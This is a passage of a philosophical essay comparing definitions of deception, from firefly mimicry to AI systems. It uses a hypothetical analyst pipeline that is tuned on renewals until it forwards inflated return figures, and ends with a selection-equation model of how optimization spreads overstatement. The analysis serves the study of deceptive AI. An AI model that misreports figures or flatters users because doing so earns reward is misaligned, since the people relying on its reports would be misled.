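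Requiring a copy is useful for excluding parasites that alter their host's nervous system so that it swims up to where predators will eat it. Artiga and Paternotte had admitted that a full theory might have to exclude such cases, and the revised definition does, since the parasite isn't copying anything. But the requirement excludes hardly any lies, because nearly every believable falsehood resembles something true. The model, meaning the thing copied, doesn't have to exist, they say, since one caterpillar looks like a snake but like no particular species of snake. In the same way, a liar's new sentence copies what an honest speaker would have said. Even a double bluff can meet the requirement. When someone truthfully says that a road is dangerous to a listener who will assume the opposite, the statement copies a liar's.

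### The result and the function

Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, defends a functional definition for people as well as animals. His four conditions involve a behavior or trait M, a result F and a context C. For the firefly, M is the flash, F is the meal, and C is a summer night with *Photinus* males overhead.

1. F is the result of M in C. Food tends to come down when she flashes.
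2. M produces F by misleading. The males come down to mate.
3. The function of M in C is to mislead.
4. M contributes to misleading someone, in part because of that function.

Only the conditions about function and success (3 and 4) are necessary, and together they are sufficient. The conditions about the result explain why the deceiver deceives. A hog-nosed snake that plays dead to put off predators may also fool a passing deer. This is still deception, though fooling deer never benefited the snake. Krstić illustrates the difference between deceiving someone and getting the result with a swindler who says that your distant uncle in Nigeria has left you a fortune and asks for ten dollars in fees. You might disbelieve him but give him the money out of pity, so that he gets the result without deceiving you. Or you might believe him but not have ten dollars, in which case he has deceived you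 but gets nothing.

Misleading counts as the function, and the meal as the result, under a rule that Krstić takes from Garson's later work, which says that a thing's function is its most immediate selected effect and whatever follows is a result. On this rule, the heart's function is to beat, and blood circulation is a result. The rule is controversial, and Artiga, among others, has argued against it.

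Under this rule, function also depends on which item one asks about. The flash's function is to mislead the male, but the function of the nerve impulse behind it is to light the lantern. In a system with several parts, a part's immediate effect is usually on another part. In the analyst pipeline, for example, the selector passes a figure to the writer agent and never addresses the client.

### Wanting the result without meaning to mislead

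Fashionable women in Renaissance Venice put an extract of the poisonous plant belladonna in their eyes because it widened their pupils and made them look more beautiful. Krstić explains this effect using modern research, which found that people's pupils grow largest when they look at someone who arouses them, and that men are most attracted to women with large pupils. He concludes that belladonna made a woman look more attractive by giving the false impression that she was aroused.

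The four conditions then hold. Looking attractive is the result, wide pupils produce it by giving a false impression, and giving that impression is their function. But the women didn't know the impression was false. They thought large pupils were simply beautiful, as one might think of blue eyes, and someone can't intend to give a false impression if she has no idea she is giving one. Like the firefly, they got what they wanted by misleading, but they intended only to look attractive.

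If Krstić is right, deception doesn't require intention, even among beings capable of forming intentions. But the example depends on his explanation of why men are attracted to large pupils. Perhaps men like them because, over many generations, those who did had more children, and no man who sees them forms any view about whether the woman is aroused. In that case no one forms a false impression, and by the definition in *Deception as Mimicry* the women were not deceiving anybody. To show that a behavior has the function of misleading, we have to show that a false impression produces the response, not just that people respond to the behavior and that it correlates with something false.

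Krstić considers another objection, that his argument is circular. He uses cases like the Venetian ladies' belladonna to support his theory, and then uses the theory to show that these are cases of deception. He answers that the payoff accounts and Birch's account also classify them as deception, and that each has a parallel among animals, such as markings that make an animal's horns look bigger. This answer helps, but it will not persuade people who believe that human deception requires intention. They will say that theories made for animals were never meant to apply to humans.

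### What the book adds

The book aims to give a single account of animal deception, human deception and self-deception. Self-deception has long puzzled philosophers because a person who set out to deceive herself would have to know the truth she was hiding and also hide the plan from herself. If deception requires only a behavior whose function is to mislead, she can deceive herself without any plan.

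Because the conditions include context, the same behavior can be deceptive on one occasion and innocent on another. Playing dead has the function of misleading when a bear is near, but not on a stage. Including context also explains the case of Juliet, who takes a potion to seem dead. Her trick performs its function even when it fools Romeo, who was supposed to know about it. Krstić says that she misled Romeo by accident, since the messenger never reached him, but that it was no accident that someone who saw her was misled.

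Krstić argues that some deceptive behavior is an automatic response to a stimulus, and the person intends neither to mislead nor to bring about the result. Deception also doesn't have to benefit the deceiver. He mentions parents who convince themselves they were to blame for a child's death from leukemia, which seems to do them no good. A behavior can continue after it stops being useful, or occur in the wrong situation, as a heart may go on beating when separated from the blood vessels.

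These examples are hard to reconcile with his own theory of function. Unless somebody's intention supplies the function, it has to come from selection, so the misleading must have been beneficial at some point. A habit could meet this condition if it used to help, or if it evolved to fool other people and now fools its owner. A self-deceiving habit that never benefited anyone would have no such function, so by his definition it would only be a mistake.

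*A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (Krstić 2025) distinguishes mistakes from accidents using J. L. Austin's example of two donkeys in a field, one yours and one mine. If I shoot yours because I think it is mine, that is a mistake. If I aim at mine and it moves just as I fire, so that I hit yours, that is an accident. Many accounts of self-deception describe someone whose wishes bias his reasoning, such as a student who takes a classmate's refusals as playing hard to get. His false belief is no accident, because the bias predictably leads to it. But Krstić says it is still a mistake unless misleading is the function of what the student does. Similarly, before anyone has begun choosing among scales, the shop scale that always reads heavy errs predictably, but misleading is not its function.

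It can be hard to tell a function from a by-product. Krstić says that when people reinterpret evidence to make their attitudes consistent again, the function is consistency and any false belief is a mistake. But one could also say that they achieve consistency by misleading themselves, as the snake achieves safety by misleading predators. The answer depends on whether the false beliefs helped preserve the mental habit. If the habit would have been kept even if it had led only to true beliefs, the false ones are by-products.

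### Birch's alternative

Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, also wants to allow deception that doesn't benefit the deceiver. He complains that some definitions make this impossible, while others make it too easy by counting useful but ambiguous information as deceptive. On his account, deception is the strategic exploitation of a receiver. Suppose a sender sends a signal S when the actual state is X. As Krstić sets out the conditions, the signal is deceptive if and only if:

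- S elicits some behavior B from the receiver.
- It does so not because B benefits the receiver in X, but because B benefits receivers in some other state X′, and S makes that state more probable from the receiver's standpoint: P(X′ | S) > P(X′).
- Sending S in X is part of a strategy, meaning a pattern of behavior that can be passed on, of the form "in this context, do that".
- Selection has maintained the strategy at least partly because of the payoffs that come from receivers' doing B in X.

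Birch's conditions can handle the male firefly who allows for predators, and who by some measures is better informed after a predator's flash. The flash is still deceptive because it also raises the probability, from his point of view, that a mate is present. He lands because landing benefits him when there is a mate, and predators keep flashing because males land. The conditions give the right result for the monarch butterfly too. Avoiding a monarch is good for the bird, so the butterfly's signal does not exploit it and is not deceptive.

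Birch and the functionalists disagree about cases in which the receiver's behavior doesn't change. Suppose a client believes the inflated figure in the report but would have renewed the subscription anyway. The report hasn't elicited any behavior from him, so Birch's conditions aren't met. For the functionalists, the client's false belief is enough, provided that the report has the function of causing it. Artiga and Paternotte point out that, in general, successful deception may not alter behavior in a given situation. They also object that Birch's account, like other signaling accounts, leaves out deception without signals.

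An observer can check more of Birch's account than of the functionalists'. Biologists can watch what the male does and see who benefits, while the functionalists have to establish what state the male is in and whether it is false. This advantage matters less when the receivers are people, who can say what they believe.

### The first deceptive flash

Suppose a chance mutation led a *Photuris* female to become the first to answer a *Photinus* male after the right delay and eat him. On the functional view, her flash did not have the function of misleading, because none of her ancestors had gained anything by doing this. If her descendants thrived on such meals, their flashes did have that function. Yet the males saw the same flash and were eaten in both cases, so it seems odd that only the later ones were deceived.

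For McWhirter, the first mimic can already be a deceiver, because it departs from the average use of the signal at that moment. Artiga and Paternotte think this is a defect in his account. If a sudden mutation made part of a population misuse a signal, the misuse would be common, but not because of anything it achieved. They compare this case to a collective error, and they accept that deception without intention depends on the past. Birch can't agree with McWhirter here, because his own conditions for deception require that selection has maintained the strategy.

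Some critics worry instead that deceptive traits never last long enough to acquire a function, because receivers get better at detecting them and mimics change in response. Artiga and Paternotte answer with Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory, on which a trait's function is whatever explains why it has recently been maintained. Male scorpion flies that imitate females to steal other males' gifts of food have never taken over their species, but nobody doubts that the imitation is an adaptation. Artiga and Paternotte concede that there may be no principled way to say how recent the relevant history has to be. There may also be no principled way to say how many meals a lucky flash must bring before it counts as deceptive.

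One could avoid history altogether by using the causal-role theory, on which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system it belongs to now. In *How to be a function pluralist*, Garson rejects the proposal that this theory suits fields such as neuroscience and psychology while the selected-effects theory suits evolutionary biology. He thinks that several ideas of function have a place within each field. The causal-role theory would count the first mimic as a deceiver, but it would also count a scale that reads heavy on the day it leaves the factory, since the error already contributes to the shop's income. The selected-effects theory avoids this because it makes the error's function depend on why the scale is still there.

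The problem of missing history mainly affects senders without intentions, because only they depend on the past for a function. A person who tells a lie nobody has told before needs no history, since on Artiga and Paternotte's account the intention gives the lie its function. But philosophers wanted a functional definition for senders without intentions.

Such a sender can still do something new. A cuttlefish on the checkered floor of a laboratory tank may show a pattern that none of its ancestors showed. Although the pattern has no history of selection, it can get its function from the mechanism that matches the skin to the background, which does have one. A report written once, for one client, would likewise have to get its function from whatever process shaped the system that wrote it.

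## Definitions of deception proposed for AI systems

AI researchers who define deception usually want something they can test for or train against, and many would rather not decide whether software has beliefs and intentions. Some borrow a definition from biology. Others keep the traditional definition but replace its mental terms with something an engineer could check. These definitions classify the analyst pipeline differently. Suppose the subscription earned a client 6 percent, the ten analysts' estimates ranged from 3 to 12 percent, and the selector, after many rounds of tuning on renewals, forwarded the 12 percent estimate. The writer agent reported that figure, and the client believed it and renewed.

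### Benefit without intention

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) applies Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception in animal signaling to AI systems. Under this definition, an AI system deceives when its signal conveys a false claim and the receiver responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if the claim were true. Searcy and Nowicki exclude withholding signals because people mostly call it deceptive when the parties cooperate, and most studies of animal signaling don't assume cooperation. Kenton and colleagues include it because they want AI systems to cooperate with people.

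Here too, the receiver doesn't have to lose anything, and deception differs from error in that the sender benefits. Biologists have to infer an animal's benefit from its evolutionary fitness, which is hard to measure, but engineers choose the score they train a system to raise. Kenton and colleagues therefore hope that designers can avoid deception by changing what benefits the system, even if they can never eliminate every error.

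By this definition the pipeline deceived the client. He renewed because of the figure, which would have been sensible if the figure were true, and the pipeline's score counts renewals. The omission of the nine discarded estimates also matters if he took it to mean that the analysts agreed. The analyst that produced the 12 is harder to call a deceiver, because the company never adjusts the analysts and this one gained nothing.

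Because the definition applies to single exchanges, it can count a report as deceptive when the benefit came from luck. If the selector was still choosing at random when the company sent its first report, and it happened to forward the 12 and the client renewed, that report was deceptive too, since the renewal was worth as much as any later one. Kenton and colleagues evidently don't want this result. In defining manipulation, they explain that the benefit condition should pick out systematic behavior that the system's objective encourages. To exclude lucky cases, they would need something like Fallis and Lewis's requirement that the gain keep the signal in use.

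It is also unclear what it means for software to benefit. Kenton and colleagues suggest looking either at the training objective or at an objective inferred from the system's behavior in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, finds the training objective too narrow and thinks that inferring an objective brings back most of the difficulty of attributing preferences to AI. The pipeline is an easy case because the company explicitly defined the score.

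Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The requirement that this be systematic excludes the lucky first report and includes the tuned pipeline. They also suggest asking whether people would call the behavior deceptive if a human did it. That test works less well here, because our judgment of a human depends partly on what the human knows. We would say that a consultant who collected ten estimates and showed the client only the highest was deceiving the client, partly because the consultant knows about the other nine.

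The phrase "as a means" seems to exclude one of Park and colleagues' own examples of deception. They include language models that repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis, because engineers trained them to imitate human text. Imitation is an outcome other than truth, but a model would imitate just as well if no reader believed it, so the readers' false beliefs are a by-product and not a means to anything. In the pipeline, clients renew because they believe the reports, so their belief is a means to the renewals.

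Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a survey of the field, spell out the signaling definition as a sequence in time. At time t a signaler sends a signal Yₜ, and the receiver forms a belief Xₜ and takes an action Aₜ. The signal is deceptive if:

- Aₜ brings the signaler an actual or potential gain, immediately or later.
- Aₜ is a rational response to Xₜ, allowing for the receiver's limits.
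- Xₜ does not match what the signaler believes.

The condition about the signaler's belief is surprising, because Chen and colleagues want a definition that works whether or not AI systems have anything like mental states. Elsewhere they describe the receiver's belief as false, but here they say it may be true, as long as it differs from the signaler's. Under this condition, whether the client was deceived depends on what counts as the signaler. If it is the writer agent, which received only the 12 percent figure, then the client believes what the writer believes and there was no deception. If it is the whole pipeline, someone has to say what the pipeline believes, and the average of the ten estimates is no better a candidate than the figure in the report.

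Their treatment of hallucination, in which a model makes up content, is more helpful. Chen and colleagues call it an error when a model invents a citation because it lacks the real one, even if the invention happens to impress someone. It becomes deception when the falsehood reliably brings a benefit. An observer could check whether the signal becomes more likely as its benefit grows, whether it recurs in similar contexts and strengthens over time, and whether interfering with it experimentally changes what receivers believe and do. A well-tuned pipeline would probably meet all of these tests, and an observer could apply them without knowing what the pipeline believes.

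### The effect on the reader

Tarsney's own definition also doesn't require the sender to benefit. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the reader's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen all the available relevant information and had enough time to think. He uses what the reader would endorse as the standard, rather than what is true or what the evidence supports, to avoid licensing paternalism. A system that hid evidence of vaccine side effects might leave people with a more accurate view of vaccine safety overall, but he thinks it would still be deceiving them.

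He wants a stricter standard for AI than people apply to one another. For example, a car maker may advertise a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one. Society can tolerate this because people expect it of advertisers and are roughly as capable as they are. He doubts that this will remain true when AI can write personalized messages to millions of people.

Suppose a client who saw and considered all ten estimates would settle on 6 percent. If he guessed 5 percent before reading the report and believed 12 afterwards, the report deceived him, because it moved him from one point away to six. The same report might move a skeptical client from 0 to only 10, leaving him closer to 6 than when he began. The definition allows for such readers because it concerns the effect a statement tends to have.

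Deciding what information counts as available is harder. Tarsney means information available to humanity as a whole, such as pages on the public internet, but the discarded estimates are on the company's server. Without them, it is difficult to say what the client would believe under semi-ideal conditions, or whether the report moved him away from that belief. As one remedy, Tarsney proposes that AI-generated text carry the full, unedited model output on which it is based. That would show the client the writer's draft and perhaps the chosen analyst's notes, but not the other nine estimates, because the report was not based on them.

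Under this definition, honest errors count as deceptive if they tend to mislead. That is reasonable for Tarsney's purpose of protecting readers, but we can't use the definition to tell whether the pipeline differs from a badly made one.

### Indifference to truth

Some philosophers think "deception" is the wrong word for much of this output. In *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt described a speaker who doesn't care whether what he says is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, while a bullshitter only wants to make an impression. In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that chatbots fit this description because their makers designed them to produce plausible text. They prefer "bullshit" to "hallucination", which suggests that the program misperceived something. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference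 to truth, from hard bullshit, in which the speaker also tries to mislead people about his aims. They think chatbots clearly produce the soft kind, but whether chatbots produce the hard kind depends on whether they can have intentions.

The pipeline's tuning is indifferent in this way because it keeps whatever figures bring renewals. The same report would have gone out if the product had really earned 12 percent. Each analyst works from the records and reports what it finds, so the indifference comes from how the company chooses among their estimates.

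Chen and colleagues distinguish bullshit, where any gain is incidental, from deception, where false beliefs reliably produce the gain. On this view the tuned pipeline deceives rather than bullshits. But Frankfurt's bullshitter wants to impress people, so his success when they believe him isn't incidental. Similarly, a salesman who says whatever closes the sale doesn't care whether it is true, but he depends on his customers believing it. Both words can fit him, because "bullshit" describes his attitude to the truth and "deception" describes how he benefits from his customers' false beliefs.

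Unlike most of the other definitions, the concept of hard bullshit covers the client's mistake about what kind of document the pipeline gives him. He thinks the report is an attempt to measure his benefit, but the company has shaped it to bring renewals. He would be mistaken about this even in a month when the figure happened to be right.

### A test for intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. But if Alice's car were going to be destroyed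 anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy her car, although he knew that he would.

The test also covers means. A robot that goes to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, because if it were sure to have them it could skip that step. Some actions need several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends, and to get a tax deduction, and would keep the money if she got only one of these. In such cases the test fixes a set of outcomes together, and the intended outcomes are those in the smallest set that makes another action equally good. The charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives, is not in that set, so she did not intend to get it.

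In the formal version, a causal diagram contains the agent's decision, the events that depend on it, and the agent's utility. Guaranteeing an outcome means fixing the value of one event and working out which decision is then best. Ward and other co-authors had already used causal models to define deception in a 2023 paper. Tarsney reports their definition as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true.

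The pipeline can be treated as a single agent whose utility is the number of renewals. It forwarded the estimate of 12 percent when it could have forwarded one of 6 percent. If the client had been certain to believe 12 percent whichever estimate the pipeline forwarded, forwarding the 6 would have secured the renewal just as well, so by this test the pipeline intended him to believe 12 percent. That belief was false, and if the pipeline has no beliefs, it didn't believe the 12 percent figure was true. The pipeline therefore counts as a deceiver in nearly the traditional sense, even though none of its components aimed to deceive him.

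This depends on why high estimates bring renewals. Perhaps analysts that arrive at high figures also write clearer notes, and clients renew because they enjoy the reports. If so, holding the client's belief fixed would not make an estimate of 6 as good as one of 12, and the belief would be a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. The test separates these cases much as the functional account separates a selected effect from a by-product, but it relies on what would happen under different conditions, not on what happened in the past.

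This conclusion also depends on treating the pipeline as the agent. Ward and colleagues can infer intentions from behavior only if the agent would adapt well to changes such as the client having already decided, and would adapt only to gain utility. If the selector's rule is to forward the highest estimate, it will keep doing so even when the client's mind is made up. Only the tuning would adapt, over many renewals, so the pipeline passes the test only together with the tuning. Ward and colleagues consider a single decision by one agent. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) states a similar test for several agents, but each intention there belongs to one agent, and all the agents know the structure of the game, whereas the pipeline's analysts don't know that there is a selector. Applying either test requires first deciding whether the pipeline is one agent or twelve.

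Some experimenters include intention in their definition of deception and others don't. Wu, Du and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, adapt a definition from psychology in which a model deceives when it deliberately conceals or fabricates facts to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. The pipeline as described doesn't meet this definition. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, use a functional definition that doesn't require intention. Experiments using these two definitions could reach different conclusions about the same model.

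### Goals, and beliefs in a thin sense

Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, sets a minimal condition for deception and then describes how systems that meet it differ. To be capable of deception, a system must be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. According to Thormann, Dung is willing to ascribe a goal whenever doing so helps to explain or predict behavior, even if nothing inside the system represents the goal and uses it to guide behavior. Ascribing the goal of renewals to the pipeline helps to predict, for example, that its reports would become more cautious if clients began to reward caution, so the pipeline meets the condition.

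Dung then rates systems for skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness (whether a system has explicit internal representations) and situational awareness. The pipeline might be quite skillful, since its reports fool people, but it would rate low on explicitness and situational awareness. These ratings are a sensible way to say that the pipeline deceives while distinguishing it from a model that plans a lie.

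Neither Dung nor Tarsney proposes a general definition of deception, but Thormann objects that their conditions would not meet the error condition if used as one. In his first example, Mary believes that it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. John laughs at her, and she shows him the phone because she hates being belittled by him. He then believes it too. Mary has given John a false belief because his believing her served her goal, but she made an honest mistake. In the second example, a language model has wrongly learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji. When a user asks for a source, the model links to a forum post that convinces her. If the model's goal is to satisfy users, it meets Dung's condition, even though it only told her what it represents as true.

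Thormann therefore keeps belief and desire in his definition, but in a generalized form that he calls g-beliefs and g-desires. These are states that together have the function of causing behavior that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. Each must be able to vary without the other, and the behavior must change when either does. Even a thermostat qualifies, because its measured temperature and its target can change independently. An animal's alarm call that always triggers the same flight is not enough, because the information and the response cannot vary separately.

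On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone when it causes them to g-believe a false claim and its behavior results from three states. The system must g-believe that the claim is false, g-desire that the person g-believe it, and g-believe that its behavior will have this effect. A thermostat can't do this, because it has no states about anyone else's beliefs.

The pipeline doesn't qualify either, at least as described. The list of ten estimates, nine of them below 12 percent, is the best candidate for a g-belief that 12 percent is wrong. But if the selector uses the list only to find the highest number, it will behave the same way whether that number is right or wrong. Nothing in the pipeline has the function of tracking what clients believe.

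Thormann thinks that this makes a system less dangerous. He argues that a system needs internal states that carry information about its situation to tailor falsehoods to different people, and that it would be a huge coincidence if it had such states without being selected or designed to have them. A system without them is probably limited to crude reflexes. But Thormann overlooks that a company can do the tailoring from outside. If it tunes one selector on hotels and another on dentists, each group will get the sort of report that it finds convincing, though neither selector represents what hotel managers or dentists believe. The pipeline couldn't adjust to a suspicious client mid-conversation, but it could still be well adapted to clients in general.

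### Whether function answers the objection

A selected-effect function can separate deception from error without any g-beliefs. People show each other their phones because phones nearly always give the right date, so misinforming isn't the function of Mary's act, even though the act served her that afternoon. The seahorse answer is deceptive if training kept such answers because they persuaded users of false things. But if training rewarded the model for citing sources because sources are usually sound, the link to the forum was a useful habit gone wrong. Thormann's examples work because misleading someone serves a goal on one occasion, but that doesn't explain why the behavior exists.

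Thormann could press the point with a different case. Suppose that many users half remember a seahorse emoji and reward the model for confirming that it exists, until the model comes to represent the claim as true. Its answers might still count as deceptive under the functional definition, although the model is now sincere. Thormann would disagree, because he thinks that what a system g-believes is more relevant to strategic deception than whether a falsehood serves its goals. But functionalists can accept that the answers are deceptive, since they already allow that a habit that evolved to fool others may also fool its owner. The pipeline is similar in that its analysts are sincere but its selection process gives no weight to their sincerity.

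The two sides still differ over cases that aren't errors. An opossum may play dead as a reflex, and a chatbot may agree with users only because disagreement earned bad ratings. Thormann excludes both because he is defining strategic deception, which he takes to require flexible control. He doesn't need to call them errors, though, and it would be strange to do so when these behaviors persist because they succeed. He also defines g-beliefs and g-desires by the same kind of historical function that Artiga and Paternotte use. His objection therefore works against definitions that consider only the effect on the reader or a goal served on the occasion, but it does not show that whatever misleads without beliefs and desires is merely in error.

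### Two legal tests

Regulators have long dealt with misleading claims by organizations whose intentions are hard to prove. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission said it would look for a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. "Material" means likely to affect what consumers decide about a product. The Commission doesn't have to show that the seller intended to mislead, or that anyone was actually misled. Intention can still serve as evidence, because the Commission infers that an implied claim was material if the seller meant to make it.

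The report to the client would probably meet this test, assuming that he counts as a consumer. It makes an explicit claim about what the product earned him, and he renews partly because of that claim. But the company would be the one breaking the law, and the Commission would have no reason to ask whether the pipeline itself deceives. The company could also break the law through an honest mistake, so the test isn't designed to meet the error condition.

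Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that deploy subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. The word "effect" suggests that nobody has to intend the distortion, but "purposefully" suggests that some purpose is required. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give more weight to effect, noting that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training even if its provider did not intend it. The Act's preamble also says that the provider need not have intended harm.

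The prohibition applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Renewing a subscription that earns half of what the client thinks might satisfy the condition about decisions, but it would rarely cause significant harm. A pipeline that produced medical or investment advice in the same way would be more likely to fall under the prohibition.

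The table applies each definition to the tuned pipeline.

| Definition | What it requires | Is the pipeline deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | A response that benefits the system and suits a false claim | Yes, but so is a lucky report before tuning |
| Park and colleagues | Systematic false beliefs as a means to something other than truth | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | A gain, and a belief that differs from the signaler's | Depends on what the pipeline believes |
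| Tarsney | A tendency to move readers away from what they would endorse if informed | Yes, if the discarded estimates count as available |
| Hicks, Humphries and Slater | Indifference to truth | They would call it bullshit |
| Ward and colleagues | An intended false belief that the deceiver doesn't hold | Yes, if the pipeline and its tuning are one agent |
| Wu and colleagues | A deliberate attempt to cause a belief that the model considers false | No |
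| Dung | False beliefs that serve the system's goals | Yes, minimally |
| Thormann | G-beliefs and g-desires about the receiver's beliefs | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission | A material claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Yes, but the company is responsible |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and risk significant harm | Probably not, for lack of harm |

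## How optimization could make misleading a function

On a functional account, the analyst pipeline deceives its clients only if misleading them helps explain why its reports look the way they do. Natural selection explains the firefly's flash in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, such selection requires a population that varies, offspring that inherit some of that variation, and a struggle for existence that acts on it. Optimization is similar in that outputs vary, something scores them, and the process keeps or multiplies those that score well. If the score depends on how receivers respond, and they respond better to something false, the process can keep a misleading output because it misleads.

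### Where each step happens

| Method | What varies | What sets the score | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Several answers to the same prompt | A program that predicts people's rankings | Changes inside the model that make high-scoring answers likelier |
| Best-of-n choice | Several answers to the same prompt | The same kind of program, or a person | Only the chosen answer |
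| Prompt search | Wordings of the instructions | The results each wording gets | The best wordings, and often new variants of them |
| Market testing | Versions of a report or product | Purchases or renewals | The version that sells |

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. Engineers choose prompts that might draw out bad answers, such as a factual question with only one true answer. The model answers each prompt several times, and human workers rank the answers by stated norms, which usually include truthfulness. The engineers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and adjust the language model to score well with it. In one widely used method, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the update makes those that score above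 the group's average more probable.

The receiver here is the rater who ranks the answers, not the user of the finished chatbot. An answer could get its score by misleading a rater, and it would mislead users only to the extent that they resemble raters. In market testing, by contrast, customers set the score themselves.

Best-of-n selection can greatly change which answers are released without changing the model. Suppose one answer in ten overstates something, and the scorer always ranks overstated answers above the others. Choosing the best of ten then releases an overstated answer 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but the model's next ten answers will still contain one overstated answer on average. If anything acquires a function here, it is the scorer, and only if someone keeps using it because of the results of its choices.

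Variation need not be random. In prompt search, an engineer or a language model may write new wordings with some idea of what will work. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a more extreme case, in which AI systems design their own successors and people decide only which systems get computing power.

### The selection equation

Suppose a company tries out many variants of something. Variant *i* makes up a share qᵢ of the total, earns a score wᵢ, and has a misleadingness zᵢ, which measures how far it leaves receivers from the truth. The company copies variants in proportion to their scores. Each variant's new share is then qᵢwᵢ/w̄, where w̄ is the mean score, and the new average misleadingness is Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ/w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, gives the change:

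Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when the more misleading variants tend to score higher. It is the first term of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. The second term covers changes that happen during copying, as when an editor alters a prompt while reusing it. Neither term includes what anyone intends or knows.

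*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for reinforcement learning of language models. It treats each prompt-answer pair as a member of the population and replaces the score with the ratio of the answer's probability after an update to its probability before. These ratios average 1, so the equation doesn't need to divide by the mean. An update rarely raises an answer's probability in exact proportion to its reward, so in reinforcement learning the equation is exact with the probability ratio but only a rough guide with the score.

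### Ten rounds of renewals

In this case, the company leaves the pipeline's selector alone and tunes only the writer agent's instructions. It has many variants of the instructions, and 10 percent of them happen to produce overstated reports. For example, one variant may ask for an upbeat summary, and the writer rounds the estimate up. Clients renew after 80 percent of overstated reports and 50 percent of accurate ones. After each round, the company copies the variants in proportion to their renewals.

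Let z be 1 for a variant that overstates and 0 for one that doesn't. The mean score is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53. The average of w × z is 0.08, so the covariance is 0.08 − 0.53 × 0.1 = 0.027. Dividing this by the mean score gives 0.051, so the overstating share rises from 10 to about 15 percent. Later rounds are easier to calculate from the ratio of overstating to accurate variants, which starts at 1 to 9 and is multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 each round.

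| Round | Variants that overstate | Clients who renew |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 53% |
| 1 | 15% | 55% |
| 2 | 22% | 57% |
| 3 | 31% | 59% |
| 4 | 42% | 63% |
| 5 | 54% | 66% |
| 10 | 92% | 78% |

The company sees only the renewals, which improve every time. Harris shows that they must if copying is exact, because the mean score then rises in each round by the variance of the scores divided by their mean, and a variance is never negative. This is a version of the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem about natural selection.

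Inexact copying can work against the trend. Suppose a reviewer checks some of the instructions between rounds and corrects 5 percent of the variants that overstate, taking them for ordinary mistakes. The overstating share still climbs and settles at about 87 percent. To drive it toward zero, she would have to correct at least three in eight of the overstating variants each round. At lower rates, selection keeps them from dying out.

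The forecast also assumes that the two renewal rates never change. Soubki and colleagues point out that the equation accounts for past changes but cannot predict later ones without a further assumption. Here, the assumption is that clients won't find out and begin to discount the reports.

### Selection of and selection for

Overstatement spread in this example, but that doesn't yet make misleading its function. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the relevant distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using a children's toy. *From Toys to Games* describes the toy as a stack of four platforms with holes in them, the widest holes at the top and the narrowest at the bottom, containing balls of different sizes and colors. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom when the toy is shaken. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness, because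 their size let them through.

*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection *of* a trait, where individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, from selection *for* a trait, where having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. A selected-effect function requires selection *for* a trait. The selection equation deals only with selection *of* a trait, since the covariance between misleadingness and renewals is the same whether or not misleading caused the renewals.

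Selecting for one trait can also produce others. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues call traits like these hitchhikers, and they produced one in a small language model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, such as that another person had suggested D. Only correct answers were rewarded. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in later tests. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among four options, changing the hint had almost no effect on the model's answers at the end of training. The models that followed hints regularly gave wrong answers, even though wrong answers were never rewarded.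 Training selected for following hints because the hints were usually right, and the errors were a by-product.

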